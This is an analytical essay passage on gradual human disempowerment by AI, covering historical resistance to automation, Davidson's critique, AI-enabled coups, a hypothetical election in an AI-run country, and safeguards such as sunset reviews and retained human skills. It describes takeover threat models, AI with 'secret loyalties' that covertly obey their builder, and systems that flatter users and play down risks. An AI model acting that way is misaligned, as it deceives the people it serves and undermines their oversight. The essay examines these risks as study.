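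In the invented example above, resistance prevents a total loss of influence only if it is strong enough. If the public won back a tenth of its accumulated losses every year, it would lose all its influence in the nineteenth year instead of the fourteenth. If it won back three-tenths, its losses would level off at 20 points, leaving it with 80. Real resistance would also get harder over time, because people who have lost influence have less power to resist.

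Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and soldiers put down the Luddites. The Swing rioters had more success against threshing machines. The courts punished them harshly too, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months and won limits on the use of AI, but the studios still needed writers then. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier victims of automation.

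People may also react before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden change in society caused by the expectation alone of very advanced AI. A warning could then turn out wrong because it frightened people into preventing the predicted outcome.

AI will probably spread at different speeds, too, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate it differently. People elsewhere could compare their lives with those in a slower country, which they couldn't do if life changed everywhere at once. Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in these differences, because countries that hold back may end up poorer and weaker than those that don't.

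Jedlička's examples suggest that a quiet slide into dependence is less likely, but they offer little evidence about who would win if the public fought back. The paper acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that escaping past dangers doesn't guarantee escaping the next one.

#### Job loss as an alarm

People notice losing a job much more easily than losing a constitutional check, so job losses might alert them while they could still act. But the warning could come late. In a simplified model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages grow at first and collapse only as AI approaches the point where it can do everything.

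Suppose a lawyer's typical case consists of ten one-hour tasks. When AI can do nine of them, she can finish ten cases in the time one used to take. As long as there are enough clients, she earns more and has good reason to like AI. When AI can do the tenth task too, her firm no longer needs her. If this happens to translators one year and accountants three years later, each group may end up protesting alone.

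#### Help from AI itself

Competition between AI companies might protect people, since no single system would be in control and unhappy users could switch. But switching protects users only if they recognize when a system is bad for them, and Claude's users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly than others. Competition also gives companies a reason to hand decisions to AI.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, criticizes the theory in rough notes called *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. They could ask truthful AI systems where events were heading, and every citizen could have an AI that represented their political interests. He adds that handing decisions to AI might even be the right choice if the AI shared people's goals and was wiser and less selfish than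 human officials.

Davidson also thinks the theory needs AI that stays slightly faulty for years. Badly faulty AI might seize power, and good AI would help people. Millions of AI researchers could be working on the slight faults, so that state might not last. The notes also include an attempt at the strongest case for the other side. In that scenario, about 20 leading companies offer systems that flatter users and play down long-term risks, because users choose them. Truthful systems are also on sale, but most people don't want them.

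AI could help citizens watch the powerful. A system that compared every branch's accounts might have spotted the pattern in Horizon's false shortfalls within months, but it would have needed records that Fujitsu and the Post Office kept to themselves. Venezuela's opposition proved without needing AI that it had won the 2024 election, but Maduro stayed in office. AI can make it easier to notice harm and to coordinate, but people still need access to the evidence and a way to force change.

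### Rule by a few people with AI

Davidson sees a gap in Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument. If AI systems own nothing, whatever they earn belongs to the people who own them, and governments could tax any AI that did have an income. So humans as a group would stay rich. But owners can't count on staying powerful. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

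Most people own little capital, so even if owners kept control, they would be a small group. This leads to the opposite worry, that only a few humans will stay in charge of AI. Davidson guesses that, if developers learn to make AI do what they intend, a few people gaining extreme power is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power. This is only a guess, but it reflects a sensible question about why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let competition ruin them when their own AI systems could warn them.

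In 2025 Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. A leader with an obedient AI workforce would need far fewer of the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. The researchers also warned of *secret loyalties*, in which an AI appears to serve a government or an army but obeys whoever built the loyalty into it.

A few people could also end up in control without a coup, if everyone else gradually lost their wages and bargaining power.

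Rule by a few resembles the historical cases more closely than a handover to AI does. A leader can promise prosperity, win an election and take the blame when life gets worse, so people know whom to turn against. In the past, they also had help from officials. Pinochet's fellow commanders refused to sign his decree, and a Hungarian police captain told the public what he had seen. If a ruler's commanders and police were software, people might not have that help.

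The two dangers also differ in who would want to reverse them. If everyone were losing influence, presidents and company owners would have as much reason as anyone to stop the loss, and would be better placed to do so. But they would resist a reversal if they were the ones gaining influence.

### An election in an automated country

Imagine a country where AI systems run the ministries and the police, and do most of the work that the government taxes. The country votes as Hungary did in April 2026, giving a new party two-thirds of the seats, and the old prime minister concedes.

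The campaign was probably harder to win than Hungary's. Few people work inside the police or the ministries, so few can reveal what goes on there. Detailed records of everything the AI did could be even better evidence than an officer's memory, but only if someone outside the government could get them.

A new prime minister needs control of the AI systems on the first day. If the systems obey whoever legally holds the office, the transition could go better than it did in Hungary, because the prime minister could give the entire administration new instructions in an afternoon. But the old ruling party, or a contractor friendly to it, may have kept the passwords, and the police systems may secretly follow the former leader's orders. The new prime minister would then have little power beyond the title, and there would be no human officers to win over.

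Suppose that the systems do obey. With two-thirds of the seats, the winner can pass any law and change the constitution, but it is harder to know whether the systems are applying the new laws correctly. Parliament might order the benefits system to stop cutting off people who miss an appointment. Officials then check 1,000 decisions at random and find no mistakes. If the system still gets one decision in 2,000 wrong, a check of that size has a 61 percent chance of finding nothing. Over 10 million decisions, the system would wrongly cut off about 5,000 people. Another AI could check all 10 million, which would help as long as it didn't share the first one's fault.

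The winner also promised to limit what AI companies may do. Those companies provide 80 of every 100 units of government revenue, and the government spends 60 on incomes for people who no longer have jobs. If companies that pay a quarter of the AI taxes move abroad in protest, revenue falls to 80. That leaves 20 for hospitals, schools and everything else, down from 40. Dependence on outside money, which probably helped to restrain Orbán, here restrains the voters who have just removed their government.

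Finally, the winner decides to put human officers back in charge of policing. The country needs 20,000 of them but can train only 1,000 a year, because most of the people who could teach the job have retired. Rebuilding the force will take 20 years, or five parliamentary terms, and any later government can cancel the program.

So the election can still change who gives the orders, if the systems obey the office rather than its former holder, but it does much less to reduce the country's dependence on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing decisions to AI doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The imaginary country still has its parliament but almost nothing to replace the systems with. The new government can't fix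 that in time, because its predecessors made the important choices years before the election.

### Safeguards and how they could fail

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. They see limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule cuts into profits, the harder companies will try to get around it. Still, the historical cases suggest a few precautions that would make a handover easier to reverse.

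One way to keep a handover reversible is to review each grant of authority on a fixed date, as with Chile's 1988 vote or the end of Britain's rail contracts. A law that let AI decide benefit claims could expire after four years unless parliament renewed it. But by then there may be no one else to do the work. Renewal would then become a formality, because legislators would otherwise have to leave claims undecided.

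Someone therefore has to maintain the human skills. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns of *capability debt*, which organizations build up when they save money by replacing staff with AI. They lose the junior jobs in which people become experts, and later nobody knows how to maintain what everyone depends on. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such dependence *enfeeblement* and note that it can develop even if every AI system behaves well. A government could require its tax offices to handle 5 percent of cases without AI, so that some officials stayed in practice. But this would cost money every year and show no benefit until something went wrong, so it would be easy to cut the first time the budget was tight.

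Independent statistics could show how much influence people were losing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. They would also track how complex legislation is becoming, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. An institute outside the government could publish these figures every year, as V-Dem does for democracy. But companies can meet a target without serving its purpose. If the institute counts a decision as human whenever an employee has approved it, a company can have its employees approve hundreds of AI decisions an hour.

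Institutions also need a way to switch back that they have already tried. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, expects that making AI reliable will mostly mean rebuilding human work around it, which would leave less and less to switch back to. The Post Office had similar trouble replacing Horizon. Hospitals could practice by working without AI for a few days each year, much as they test their emergency generators. But the plan could still fail even if every hospital passed its own test. If 20 hospitals all expect to call in the same 200 retired staff, they won't have enough people when a fault in a shared system hits them all at once.
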